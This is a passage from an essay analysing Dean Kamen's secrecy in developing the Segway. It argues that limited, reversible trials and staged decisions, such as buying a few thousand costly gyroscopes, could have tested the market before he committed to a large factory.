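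Tests do expose secrets. Kamen feared that a carmaker would copy the machine, which could be fatal for an invention without legal protection. But he had filed patents, and he considered the software his equivalent of Coca-Cola's formula. In Computerworld New Zealand's *Code Name Ginger by Steve Kemper*, he says a rival could buy a Segway and work out everything except the software. If so, the secrecy was protecting a head start, and the invention itself would have been fairly safe without it.

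Kamen feared that a carmaker would beat him to the market, and the leak of January 2001 gave carmakers a chance to do so. Within weeks, a journalist had searched the public patents and concluded that the invention was a scooter, though he wrongly thought it ran on hydrogen. Drawings from a patent application soon appeared online. The public couldn't order a Segway for almost two more years, yet no carmaker beat Kamen to the market, perhaps because carmakers had less faith in the idea than he did.

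The people working for Kamen found the secrecy hard to bear. Tim Adams, the chief executive, complained that it was hard to know whether the company had the right customers, or the right plan for dealing with regulators, "if you can't talk to people". Even he needed Kamen's permission to show an outsider the machine. One investor told Kemper twice that the project needed "a sexy leak". Doug Field, the chief engineer, thought the wheelchair project had run into trouble because DEKA always asked whether something could be done, when people developing a product need to ask whether it should be.

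Kamen assured Adams before hiring him that he had no interest in manufacturing details, but then rejected every nearby factory site Adams proposed. Semiconductor Digest's *All the world’s a stage for Kamen and the tempest around Segway* (2003) quotes Kemper's view that Kamen didn't know how to run a large manufacturing company but was reluctant to give anyone else the power to do it.

Kamen could also have tested the machine more widely while keeping it largely secret. He already showed it to investors, job candidates and test riders whom he had personally cleared, and he could have cleared 40 warehouse workers too.

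### Early users and new kinds of product

A more serious objection to testing is that people can be poor judges of a product unlike anything they have used. A survey might have led Amazon to drop Amazon Web Services, for instance, since no customer had asked for it. Small trials are also limited. Kamen imagined cities designed around Segways, and a trial with 40 machines cannot show what a city would be like with a million, just as the first few telephones gave little indication of the value of a telephone network.

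Early Segway users, though, erred in the other direction. They loved riding it, but few would buy one, and their enjoyment didn't show which of them would. A trial has to last until the fun wears off, and users then have to be asked to pay. Karl Ulrich, a Wharton professor who had founded an electric scooter company, said riders wouldn't stand for more than 10 or 15 minutes at a time and would travel only half the stated range for fear of running out of power. Lending people Segways for a few weeks would have shown whether he was right.

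### Decisions that are hard to reverse

In the 2015 shareholder letter in which he praised long shots, Bezos also divided decisions into two types. Some are difficult or impossible to reverse, and he thought people should make these "one-way door" decisions slowly and after wide consultation. He called most decisions "two-way doors" because they can be reversed if they turn out badly, so a small group can make them quickly. Bezos worried that large companies use the slow process for everything and so experiment too little.

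Revealing the Segway was irreversible, and Kamen treated it that way. Committing to a large factory was nearly irreversible too, but he was much less careful about it. Lending a few prototypes under a confidentiality agreement would have been mostly reversible, but he didn't do it because it might have revealed the Segway to the public.

Staging works by splitting one irreversible decision into several reversible ones, and some decisions are hard to split this way. The company's managers wanted to buy the Segway's gyroscopes from BAE Systems, a British firm with a version ready for mass production. BAE charged 50% more than they had budgeted and wanted a guarantee of 100,000 sales in the first year, before the company had sold any machines. Kamen preferred an American supplier, Delphi, which offered a price much closer to the budget but hadn't yet developed the part, so choosing it meant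 waiting.

A third option was to pay BAE even more for a few thousand gyroscopes, if it would sell them. Each machine would have cost far more to make, and Segway might have lost money on every sale. A loss of $2,000 on each of the first 2,000 machines, for example, would have totaled $4 million. That is expensive for a market test, but Segway could have learned from 2,000 paying customers before deciding how large a factory it needed.
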